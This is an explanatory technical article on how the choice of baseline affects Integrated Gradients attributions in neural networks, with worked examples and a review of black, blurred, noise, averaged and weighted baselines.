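# Choosing the baseline in Integrated Gradients, and generating it with adversarial examples

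## How Integrated Gradients works and what the baseline does

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, its attribution, which is the feature's share of the model's output. The features are pixels in an image classifier and words or pieces of words in a text model. For images, software usually draws the attributions as a heatmap over the picture. Integrated Gradients (IG) is one of the best-known attribution methods for neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and tried it on an object recogniser, a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, two text models and a chemistry model.

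IG compares the model's output on the input being explained with its output on a second input, the baseline, which the user supplies. It then divides the difference between the two outputs among the input's features. Changing the baseline generally changes this division, and researchers have not agreed on a rule for choosing the baseline.

Attributions cannot be checked against a known correct answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that attribution divides a model's single output into *d* unknown shares, one for each feature, so infinitely many divisions are possible. In practice, the methods disagree considerably. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below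 0.5.

### Where the plain gradient fails

Attribution is easy in a linear model. The output is a weighted sum of the features, so a change in one feature contributes its weight times the size of the change. A neural network has no such fixed weights, but it does have a gradient, the list of partial derivatives that measure how fast the output changes with each feature. Multiplying each partial derivative by the change in its feature seems like the natural substitute.

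The trouble is that a gradient describes the network only in the immediate neighbourhood of one point. Sundararajan and colleagues show this with a network of one variable,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU(*z*) equals *z* when *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. The output climbs from 0 at *x* = 0 to 1 at *x* = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Take 0 as the baseline and 2 as the input. The output has gone from 0 to 1, and *x* is the only thing that changed, yet the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, so the gradient method credits *x* with nothing. Researchers call this flattening saturation. A classifier that is already nearly certain of its answer is in much the same position: small changes to any pixel barely move the output, including changes to the pixels that made it certain.

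The gradient can also attribute too much. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), an earlier paper on the same problem outside machine learning, gives the example of a firm whose spending is the product of the amount it buys, the unit price and an exchange rate. Between two quarters, the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying the gradient at the final values by the changes assigns 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These add up to 130.5, but spending rose by only 86.

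### The formula

IG replaces the gradient at one point with an average of gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input. For a model $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole rise. For the firm's spending, the same formula assigns about 8.6 to the amount, 62.3 to the price and 15.1 to the exchange rate, which add up to 86.

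For a real network nobody solves the integral exactly. The user picks a number of steps $m$, computes the gradient at $m$ equally spaced points on the line and averages:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In the saturation example, this sum gives 0.91 with 11 steps and 0.99 with 101. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent, though their translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and the baseline, and to raise $m$ if they do not.

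*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits the IG formula into a distance, $x_i - x'_i$, and the accumulated gradients. The baseline affects both, because it determines how far each feature moves and which inputs the line passes through. A feature with the same value in the input and the baseline therefore receives an attribution of exactly zero, however much the model relies on it. This is the basis of the best-known complaint against using a black image as the baseline.

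### Path methods and completeness

A straight line is not the only way to get from one point to another. Let $\gamma(t)$ be any reasonably smooth path with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$. The corresponding path method gives feature $i$

$$A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(t)}{dt}\,dt ,$$

which adds up, over the whole journey, the slope in feature $i$ times the distance that feature $i$ moves. IG is the case where $\gamma$ is straight.

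All path methods share the property of completeness: the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. The proof takes one line. By the chain rule, the integrands added over all features are the rate at which the output changes along the path, so

$$\sum_i A_i^{\gamma} = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}F(\gamma(t))\,dt = F(x) - F(x').$$

Networks with ReLU units have kinks where the gradient does not exist, and the original proof claimed completeness for too many of these functions. Lerma and Lucas (2021) give a simple counterexample in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has no partial derivatives at any point where $x_1 = x_2$, so there is no gradient to integrate along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for Lipschitz continuous functions, whose output never changes faster than some fixed multiple of the change in their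 input, provided that no stretch of the path lies on the kinks.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. For example, it can require the attributions of ten thousand pixels to sum to 0.9, but it doesn't determine each pixel's share. Sundararajan and his colleagues turned to axioms for that, because none of the experiments they considered could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model, or from the odd effects of feeding the model altered images.

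### The axioms

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this requirement in the saturation example. Second, a feature that the model does not depend on must receive zero attribution. Economists call this second part the dummy axiom.

Implementation invariance requires that two networks with equal outputs for every input receive equal attributions, even if their internal structures differ. Path methods satisfy this requirement because they use only the gradient of the function as a whole. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two other attribution methods, violate it.

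Linearity requires that if a model's output is $a$ times one model's output plus $b$ times another's, its attributions are the same weighted sum of those two models' attributions. Symmetry requires that two features receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline.

These requirements come from the economics of cost sharing, which studies how to divide a joint cost among the people whose demands cause it. Aumann and Shapley supplied the theory in a 1974 book on games with very many small players. According to the survey *The Aumann-Shapley prices* (2009), Billera, Heath and Raanan first applied it in 1978, to set telephone rates that shared the cost of the service among its users. *On the Discrete Version of the Aumann-Shapley Cost-Sharing Method* (2005) describes the simpler case where customers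 order whole units. Every unit of every good is a separate player and pays what it adds to the cost, averaged over all possible orders of arrival, and a customer pays for the units she consumes. When the units are very small, the goods that have arrived at any point in a random order are almost always close to the proportions of the final demand. Sun and Sundararajan use this to explain why the straight line appears in the limit. IG is the Aumann–Shapley rule with features in place of customers and the model's output in place of the cost.

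The main theorem comes from the same literature. In *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, Friedman (2004) proved that every additive cost-sharing method that meets the dummy axiom is a path method or a weighted average of path methods. Sundararajan and his co-authors applied the theorem to neural networks. They wrote that path methods are the only attribution methods that always satisfy implementation invariance, the dummy axiom, linearity and completeness, and that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

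Later work has had to repair both claims. In Friedman's setting, a cost never falls as demand rises and nobody pays a negative share, whereas a network's output can go down as well as up. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the transferred theorem is false as worded. A path that doubles back satisfies all four axioms but can assign a negative share in a function that only rises, which no average of monotone paths can do, because each feature on a monotone path moves in only one direction. The paper restores the result by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which forbids negative attributions whenever the output never falls on the way from baseline to input. A method that bends its path so that it doubles back therefore keeps completeness but may lose this guarantee.

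The claim about symmetry also failed. The axiom applies only to pairs of features that have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, and Lerma and Lucas construct paths that are straight in exactly those cases and curved in all others. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) introduces a method that adapts its path to the model, and proves that this method preserves symmetry too. However, in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) prove that among methods that use a single monotone path, only IG satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's unit and zero point change, as in a switch from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

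So the case for the straight line is reasonably good, if less absolute than it looked in 2017. But none of these theorems helps with the baseline, because all of them take it as given. Each has the form "for a model, an input and a baseline, the attributions must…", and IG meets the conditions for every baseline one cares to insert. Even affine scale invariance, which sounds as though it concerned the zero point, moves the baseline along with the scale. (The theorems also assume that the baseline stays put when the model changes; one computed from the model can cost IG its linearity.)

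A photograph has no natural baseline, whereas cost sharing and the spending example both do. In cost sharing, the baseline is zero demand, which costs nothing, and there is no other candidate. In the spending example, the baseline is the firm's figures from last quarter.

### One function, several baselines

A small example shows how much the attributions depend on the baseline. Let $F = x_1 x_2$ and the input be (1, 2), where the output is 2. The partial derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are $x_2$ and $x_1$, respectively.

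With the baseline (0, 0), the points on the line are $(\alpha, 2\alpha)$. The attribution of $x_1$ is $1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha\,d\alpha = 1$, and that of $x_2$ is also $2 \times \int_0^1 \alpha\,d\alpha = 1$.

With the baseline (1, 0), the points are $(1, 2\alpha)$. Since $x_1$ is constant, its attribution is 0, and the attribution of $x_2$ is $2 \times \int_0^1 1\,d\alpha = 2$.

Both baselines have an output of exactly zero, so both pass the test that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, a near-zero score at the baseline. Both totals are 2, as completeness demands. And there are more such baselines:

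| Baseline | Output at baseline | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (3, 0) | 0 | −2 | 4 | 2 |

In general, a baseline $(a, 0)$ gives $1 - a$ to the first feature and $1 + a$ to the second. Varying $a$ can produce any split that sums to 2, even though all of these baselines score zero.

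The reason is clear if we write the function in terms of each feature's distance from the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides a product of such distances in proportion to how often each feature occurs in it. With the baseline (0, 0), $x_1 x_2$ is a single product in which each feature occurs once, so IG splits the attribution equally. With the baseline (1, 0), the same function is $(x_1 - 1)x_2 + x_2$. The first term is zero at the input, because $x_1$ is still 1, and the second contains only $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets all the attribution.

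Choosing a better path for IG would not remove this dependence on the baseline. For functions of this kind, in which each variable appears at most once in every product, Sun and Sundararajan prove that a short list of axioms leaves exactly one attribution method, and its attributions still depend on the baseline. Both splits are valid because they measure different things. The baseline (0, 0) measures what the two features add together when both start out absent, while (1, 0) measures what the second adds when the first is already present.

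### Scores, attacks and curves

Much of the work on choosing a baseline searches for it outside the class the model predicts, and uses some terms from image classification and from research on fooling image classifiers.

A classifier computes one unbounded number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to 1, $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Either the logit or the probability can serve as the class score that IG explains. The original IG experiments on images used the probability, Sarpong and Commey define the score as the logit, and Wang and colleagues allow both. The softmax adds its own saturation. For example, in a two-class model whose other logit is 0, raising $z_c$ from 5 to 10 raises the probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995. A probability can also rise just because another class's logit fell. A near-zero probability means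 that the model strongly favors other classes. A logit of zero has no meaning by itself, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's top prediction changes from one class to another. On the boundary between two classes, their scores are equal, whether measured as logits or probabilities, because the softmax preserves order.

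An adversarial example is an input changed slightly, by a search that uses the model, so that the model predicts another class. A person usually sees no difference. The adversarial class is the false class towards which the search moves the input. Sundararajan and colleagues knew that such inputs could pass their near-zero test. They noted that a microscope picture with a tiny, carefully designed change can score zero for "elephant", and that using it as a baseline could leave artefacts of its construction in the attributions. They wanted a baseline with no signal.

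Most adversarial attacks follow the gradient. The simplest takes one sign step: it computes the gradient of the adversarial class's score with respect to the pixels, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in that direction,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{\text{adv}}(x)\big).$$

Because every pixel moves, many invisible changes add up to a large change in the score. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps of the same kind. After each step, it projects the result back into the permitted region, usually by clipping each pixel to within $\epsilon$ of its original value and to the valid brightness range. The search normally crosses the decision boundary, and the points it visits form a path between two classes.

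Researchers usually compare attribution methods on images by their insertion and deletion scores. The deletion test removes pixels from the full image in order of attribution, highest first, and records the class probability after each removal. If the attributions picked out the pixels that mattered, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small. The insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Lundstrom and colleagues adapted the procedure to a network's internal neurons. They found that removing neurons in order of attribution quickly destroyed accuracy in an early convolutional layer, while the order hardly mattered in a layer near the output. Removing a pixel means replacing it with something else, so whoever runs the test has to decide what an absent pixel looks like, much as one does when choosing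 a baseline.

Methods for choosing a baseline differ mainly in the purpose of comparing the input with it. The oldest use one fixed input, such as a black image, to represent missing information. Others average over many baselines or use an input for which the model's prediction is neutral. Adversarial Gradient Integration (2021) and several related methods use the model's gradients to search for a baseline in another class. Another group of methods requires a baseline from another class to also look like a realistic example of that class.

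## A fixed input that stands for missing features

The simplest policy is to use the same baseline for every input, usually zero. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image, in which every pixel value is zero, for both of their image models. For text, they used zero embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers a text model uses to represent a word. In the translation model, they zeroed every embedding except those of the start and end markers. For the chemistry model, they zeroed the features of every atom and atom pair.

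Their reason comes from the way people assign blame. When we call something the cause of an outcome, we implicitly compare the outcome with what would have happened without it. It is hard to say what "without it" means for a pixel. A player in a cooperative game can be left out of a coalition, but most machine-learning models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs, as Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. Some value therefore has to represent missingness, the absence of a feature.

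### The case for zero

A black image is easy to specify and reproduce. A random baseline gives a somewhat different heatmap on each run, and a baseline found by a search depends on the search settings. A fixed baseline also keeps explanations comparable. If the user compares every picture with the same black image, every heatmap shows how the pixels moved the score from its value on black to its value on the picture. If the baseline is computed from the picture itself, each heatmap has a different starting point.

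Setting the baseline by convention also makes it harder to choose a heatmap because it looks good. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), users generally choose the baseline by cross-validation or by looking at the results. Someone who tries six baselines and keeps the heatmap that best outlines the object will tend to get the explanation they expected, whether or not the model works that way.

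Sundararajan and colleagues gave two rules for choosing a baseline. The first is that the model should give it a near-zero score. If the input scores 0.95 and the baseline scores 0.001, the attributions sum to 0.949, so the user can read them as a breakdown of the input's score. The second rule, which excludes adversarial examples, is that the baseline should carry no signal of its own, so that any pattern in the attributions comes from the input.

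A black image meets both rules for an object recogniser. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that an image of random noise does too, but they found that black may give cleaner pictures of edges. For text, they use an embedding vector of length zero. Training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so the zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word. However, it does not correspond to any valid text, whereas a black image is a possible photograph.

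Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the all-zero input but reject the near-zero rule. They think we describe a picture's content relative to a black picture, just as we give speed relative to the ground unless we name another reference point. Their counterexample to the near-zero rule is DETR, a model that finds objects in a photograph and outputs class scores and the coordinates of a box around each object. Given a black image, DETR still outputs class scores and boxes with nonzero coordinates. A coordinate of zero wouldn't mean "nothing there" either, since it marks the edge of the picture. Cui and Fan argue that the rule seemed workable only because classifiers end in a softmax, which pushes the probabilities of most classes towards zero. Because it is extremely hard to find an input that produces a chosen output, they choose the baseline input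 without requiring a particular output and accept whatever the model gives. IG then explains the change from that output.

This seems right about the near-zero rule, but their positive argument for zero is weaker. They hold that people and models both interpret pixel values relative to an implicit zero. However, the usual preprocessing for image classifiers subtracts the average colour of the training photographs and divides by the standard deviation. After that, a black pixel has a value of roughly −2 in each colour channel, and an array of zeros represents a mid-grey. Cui and Fan also concede that users may choose any image as the baseline, as long as they read the result as a comparison with that image. They give a good account of how to read an explanation once someone has picked the baseline.

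They would judge explanations by attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the change in output. This does not help in choosing a baseline either, because for a path method the gap measures only how accurately the integral was computed. In their DETR experiment, they used the same black baseline throughout, but the error fell from 0.27 to 0.03 when they attributed the class probability to features nearer the output, where the rest of the network is closer to linear.

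### Why black pixels get no credit

The IG attribution of a pixel is $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, and an image has a dark pixel with value 0.02 and a bright one with value 0.90. Suppose also that the average gradient is 0.5 for both, so the model is equally sensitive to each. With a black baseline, the dark pixel receives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 and the bright pixel receives 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45, which is 45 times as much. The dark pixel would need an average gradient of 22.5 to receive the same attribution as the bright one. A pixel that is exactly black receives zero attribution, whatever its gradient.

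The same two pixels get different attributions with other baselines. The table keeps both gradients at 0.5 to isolate the effect of the factor. In a real network, the gradients would change too, because the line from the baseline to the input would pass through different images.

| Baseline | Dark pixel (0.02) | Bright pixel (0.90) |
|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Grey (0.5) | −0.24 | 0.20 |
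| White (1) | −0.49 | −0.05 |

Heatmaps often leave out the sign of the attributions. Sturmfels and colleagues, for example, add up the attributions of a pixel's three colour channels and plot the absolute value of the sum. In such a heatmap, changing the baseline from black to white makes the dark pixel the important one.

They worked with Inception V4, a classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Its heatmap for a killer whale left out the black parts of the whale. Any constant colour causes the same problem for pixels of that colour. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) reports the same failure on dark objects. It adds that a black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained models, so a comparison with it may have little to do with the photographs the model normally handles.

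Whether a black baseline is suitable depends on the task. A photograph of the retina has a black surround that contains no tissue, so black is a fair way to represent missing features there. In photographs of skin lesions, dark colour is a strong sign of melanoma. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects the black baseline because a dark lesion hardly differs from it and would get almost no attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues make the same point with a table of patient data, where a blood sugar of zero would be fatal but IG with an all-zero baseline gives that reading no importance.

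Sturmfels and colleagues themselves give a reply to this objection. If black stands for absence, a black pixel is an absent feature and should get zero attribution, because it adds nothing to a black picture. But the user wanted to know why the model recognised a killer whale, and black skin is presumably part of the reason.

The disagreement is hard to settle because, as *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) points out, nearly all researchers define the baseline by missingness, but missingness has no quantitative metric, so the definition leaves the choice open. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* considers any fixed colour a questionable way to represent missing features, because black and grey also convey information in natural images. It favours inpainting, in which software fills the missing region with plausible content. The baseline is then no longer fixed, and the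 user has to choose an inpainting method.

### Blur, noise and the most distant image

Sturmfels and colleagues compare four replacements for the constant colour. Each deals with some fault of another, and each has its own.

The maximum distance baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its true value. The dark pixel above gets the baseline value 1 and the bright one gets 0. Every pixel then differs from its baseline by at least half the range, so no colour is ignored for matching the baseline. But this baseline is a crude negative of the photograph and contains a good deal of information about it, which breaks the rule that a baseline should have no signal.

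The blurred baseline replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. Sturmfels and colleagues took the idea from Fong and Vedaldi, who used blurring to delete parts of an image, and they find it close to what people mean by missing detail. Its drawback is that a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes. In the middle of an evenly coloured wall, the blurred image is the same as the original, so IG assigns almost no attribution there and more to edges and fine texture. The user also has to choose the width of the blur.

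Uniform noise gives every pixel a random value from the valid range, so it doesn't favour any colour or texture. But some baseline values will be close to the true ones by chance. If values run from 0 to 1, a baseline value has a one in ten chance of falling within 0.05 of the true value, unless the true value is near either end of the range. Those pixels lose attribution for reasons unrelated to the model, and a new draw affects different pixels. Noise is also no more natural than a black image, and the SmoothTaylor paper counts it as another outlier that the model has not encountered.

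The Gaussian baseline adds random noise to the photograph. Because the noise is centred on the true pixel values, accidental matches between the baseline and the input become more common as the standard deviation σ gets smaller. If σ is very small, the model may still recognise the picture. The scores at the baseline and the input are then close, so IG has only a small difference to distribute among the pixels. If σ is very large and the values are restricted to the valid pixel range, the baseline becomes uniform noise. One remedy for both kinds of noise is to average the attributions over many draws.

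Sturmfels and colleagues then tried to rank the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images. They ran a deletion test on the logit of the true class, replacing each removed pixel with either a mean value or its blurred version. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also removed pixels by blurring. This is suspicious because "missing" then means the same thing in the explanation and the test. Sturmfels and colleagues wondered whether uniform noise would also gain from a test that replaced pixels with noise, but left the experiment to others.

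A second test removed a whole box around the heatmap's centre of mass, because the value of a single deleted pixel can largely be inferred from its neighbours. All the baselines performed about equally, and only slightly better than a random heatmap. Objects tend to be in the middle of photographs, so even a box placed using a random heatmap will often cover them. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

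They also warn against choosing a baseline by eye. They altered MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, so that the brightness of the top left corner encoded the digit. A network trained on these images was over 99 per cent accurate and relied heavily on the corner. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, produced a sensible-looking heatmap that followed the digit's strokes. Attributions computed with training images as baselines correctly pointed to the corner. The example also shows a problem with the black baseline. The corner's brightness is proportional to the digit, so the corner is black for the digit 0, and IG with a black baseline must give it an attribution of zero.

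### When the picture resembles the baseline

If a baseline hides features that resemble it, the effect should be strongest in images full of such features. Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2024) tested for this in *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations*, using ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with common kinds of corruption. They tried three popular baselines, each on a matching type of corruption.

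On photographs with altered brightness or saturation, the black baseline produced heatmaps that missed dark parts of the objects, such as the hull of a boat and the top of a boot. On photographs with Gaussian or defocus blur, the blurred baseline produced heatmaps that were too smooth to pick out meaningful features. On photographs with Gaussian noise or shot noise, a grain typical of low light, the noise baseline produced erratic attributions that differed sharply between adjacent pixels of the same object.

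The factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ explains the black and blurred cases. Blurring an already blurred picture changes it little, so the factor is small. The noise case is slightly different because the factor itself varies randomly from pixel to pixel. Grain in the photograph adds to this variation, so the attributions would be rough even if the gradients were perfectly smooth.

The evidence is a set of example heatmaps, which show that these failures happen but not how often. They still support the main claim of Choi and colleagues, that a fixed baseline adds assumptions about colour, texture or fine detail that are not part of the trained model. The researchers also raise a problem with blur and light noise. Developers often train classifiers on blurred or noisy copies of photographs, and such a classifier can be at least as confident about the blurred baseline as about the original, in which case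 the baseline also fails the near-zero rule. Choi and colleagues instead compute a separate baseline for each model and image by gradient search.

### Keeping the baseline and changing the path

Another response is to keep the baseline but replace the straight-line path from it to the input. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, measured how much this reduces dependence on the baseline. They explained the predictions of a fairly small image classifier, ResNet-18, on 500 ImageNet images, using three path methods and three baselines: zeros, the mean of each colour channel, and a blurred copy of the input.

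Their measure was DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better. In their main ImageNet experiment with the same classifier, IG had an insertion score of 0.256 and a deletion score of 0.097, so its DiffID was 0.159. The subtraction is meant to cancel a bias. An image with half its pixels replaced looks unlike anything in the training data, and this can lower the model's confidence no matter which pixels were replaced. The effect reduces both scores, so subtracting one from the other removes some of it. If both tests use the same replacement, a random ordering of the pixels should get a DiffID near zero, because inserting a random 30 per cent of the pixels produces the same kind of image as deleting a random 70 per cent.

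| Method | Zero | Mean | Blurred | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.244 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.292 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.328 | 0.032 |

Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred one nearly doubles IG's score. IG with the blurred baseline scores higher than Guided IG with the zero baseline, although Guided IG scores clearly higher when both use zeros. Comparing path methods at a single baseline can therefore be misleading.

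Guided IG first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. Spectral IG, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, ignores the model when it builds the path and uses only the difference between the input and the baseline. For each colour channel, it treats this difference as a matrix and applies singular value decomposition, which writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns $\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top$, ordered by their strength $\sigma_k$. In natural photographs the strong patterns mostly describe broad shapes, and the weak ones fine detail and noise. The path adds the strong patterns first:

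$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \sum_k \phi_k(\alpha)\,\sigma_k u_k v_k^\top .$$

The weight $\phi_k$ rises steadily from 0 to 1 between $\alpha = s_k$ and $\alpha = s_k + \omega$, where $s_k = (1-\omega)(1 - \sigma_k/\sigma_1)$. Kim and colleagues set $\omega$ to 0.4, so the strongest pattern enters during the first 40 per cent of the path, a pattern half as strong enters between 30 and 70 per cent, and the very weakest enter during the last 40 per cent. At $\omega = 1$ all patterns enter together, and the path is the same straight line that IG uses.

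With this path, the range across the three baselines falls from 0.147 to 0.032. Kim and colleagues explain that the straight line relies entirely on the difference between baseline and input. The formula also suggests a more specific reason. On the straight line from a black baseline, a black pixel stays black, so it receives no attribution. On the spectral path it can change, because each pattern extends across the image and later patterns cancel what earlier ones added. For example, if a four-pixel picture has three pixels of brightness 1 and one black pixel, and the baseline is black, then with $\omega = 0.4$ the black pixel brightens to about 0.41 along the path and then returns to 0. If its gradient differs between the way out and the way back, it receives some attribution. However, because the path doubles back, it may lose the guarantee of non-decreasing positivity.

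The narrower range is an improvement on this measure, but it does not show which baseline to use. IG scores best with the blurred image, Guided IG with the mean and Spectral IG with zeros, so the best baseline depends on the path. The test covers one classifier and three baselines, excluding noise and white images. DiffID also uses only a heatmap's ranking of the pixels. Two heatmaps can rank quite different pixels first and still get the same score, so similar scores do not mean that the explanations agree.

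Kim and colleagues list the fixed baseline as a limitation of their method for inputs where the right baseline is ambiguous. No choice of path could remove this limitation, because a user who switches from a black baseline to a blurred one is explaining a different change in the score.

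## Many baselines, or a neutral prediction

A user who cannot defend any one baseline can use many and average the results. Erion and colleagues formalized this approach as Expected Gradients in 2021. Other researchers look for a baseline input that gives a neutral prediction, regardless of what the input looks like.

### Expected Gradients

The user chooses a distribution $D$ of baselines, most often the training data. The attribution of a feature is the average of the IG attributions it would receive from baselines drawn from $D$:

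$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

Computing a full IG integral for every baseline would be slow: 200 baselines with 50 steps each need 10,000 gradients. Expected Gradients therefore picks the position on the line at random too. Each draw samples one baseline from $D$ and one value of $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, then computes a single gradient at the corresponding point. The method averages over $k$ draws, so 200 baselines need only 200 gradients.

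Averaged over the baselines, completeness becomes

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = F(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[F(x')],$$

the output at the input minus the average output over the baselines. Over the ImageNet training images, a classifier's average probability for any one class is about 0.001, so the total is much the same as with a black image. But about one baseline in 1,000 is another picture of the same class, and the attributions from that baseline alone sum to roughly zero.

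With a limited number of draws, the equation holds only approximately. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* reports that Expected Gradients converges more slowly than IG for the same number of samples, and leaves users to decide whether avoiding blindness to one colour is worth the slower convergence.

Some of the blindness remains. In a linear model with weights $w_i$, the formula reduces to $w_i$ times the difference between $x_i$ and its average over $D$. This is IG with the average image as the baseline, so a pixel of exactly average brightness gets zero attribution. In a neural network, the gradients vary with the baseline, so the contributions from darker and lighter baselines may or may not cancel.

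Expected Gradients still requires choosing the distribution $D$, and *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* considers whether this only postpones the problem. It recommends the training data, since supervised learning already assumes that training and test examples come from one distribution. Other distributions add their own assumptions. If $D$ is Gaussian noise centred on the photograph, Expected Gradients is nearly the same as a version of SmoothGrad, an older method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Using such noise assumes that each pixel is independent of its neighbours, which is false for photographs. The article suggests that this may be why SmoothGrad's heatmaps look smooth, in which case the smoothness comes from the noise and isn't evidence about the model.

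Drawing baselines from the training data still requires choosing which examples to use. A doctor who wants to know why a model rates a patient as high-risk could compare her with all patients in the data or only with the healthy ones. Both are real distributions, but the first comparison explains why her predicted risk differs from the average for all patients, and the second explains why it differs from the average for healthy patients.

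### What an average can hide

For the earlier function $x_1 x_2$ and the input (1, 2), the baseline (3, 0) gives attributions of −2 and 4, and the baseline (−3, 0) gives 4 and −2. If $D$ contains just these two baselines in equal numbers, Expected Gradients assigns 1 to each feature, the same as IG from (0, 0). The average doesn't show that the first feature lowered the output relative to (3, 0) and raised it relative to (−3, 0).

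A partial remedy is to report the spread as well. In the example, the average size of the attributions, ignoring their sign, is 3 for each feature, while the size of the average is 1. The two differ because the attributions change sign between baselines. Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, distinguishes these quantities when discussing how to summarise a feature's importance over a dataset. He uses the size of the average because the average size describes single-baseline attributions, not the attribution his method reports. This choice is consistent with his method, but it hides the differences between baselines.

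The average can also be defended as the right answer for users who want to know how this case differs from one drawn at random from a population, since opposed comparisons should then offset each other. But this defense works only for users asking that question, and readers can't tell from a heatmap which question is being answered.

### Giving some baselines more weight

Expected Gradients gives every sampled baseline equal weight. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Weighted Integrated Gradients for Feature Attribution* that some baselines are useless for a given input, and that including many of them makes the average worse. They sample five to ten baselines for each input and compute the IG attributions from each. For each baseline, they then count how many pixels they must mask, in order of attribution, before the class score falls to half its original value. They call this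 count $D_\alpha$, with $\alpha = 0.5$, and weight each baseline in proportion to $1/D_\alpha$. If one baseline requires masking 2,000 pixels and another 8,000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted attributions sum to the output at the input minus the weighted average of the outputs at the baselines.

On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the weighting lowered the mean deletion score from 0.045 to 0.029. Tran and colleagues found reductions of 24 to 35 per cent on all six networks they tried. An improvement was to be expected, because the weights are larger for baselines whose heatmaps do well in a deletion test, and the main experiment is another deletion test. The other test compares heatmaps with outlines of the object, and the score on ResNet-50 rose from 0.390 to 0.447. This test isn't circular, but it measures whether the heatmap covers the object, and a model may rely on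 the background.

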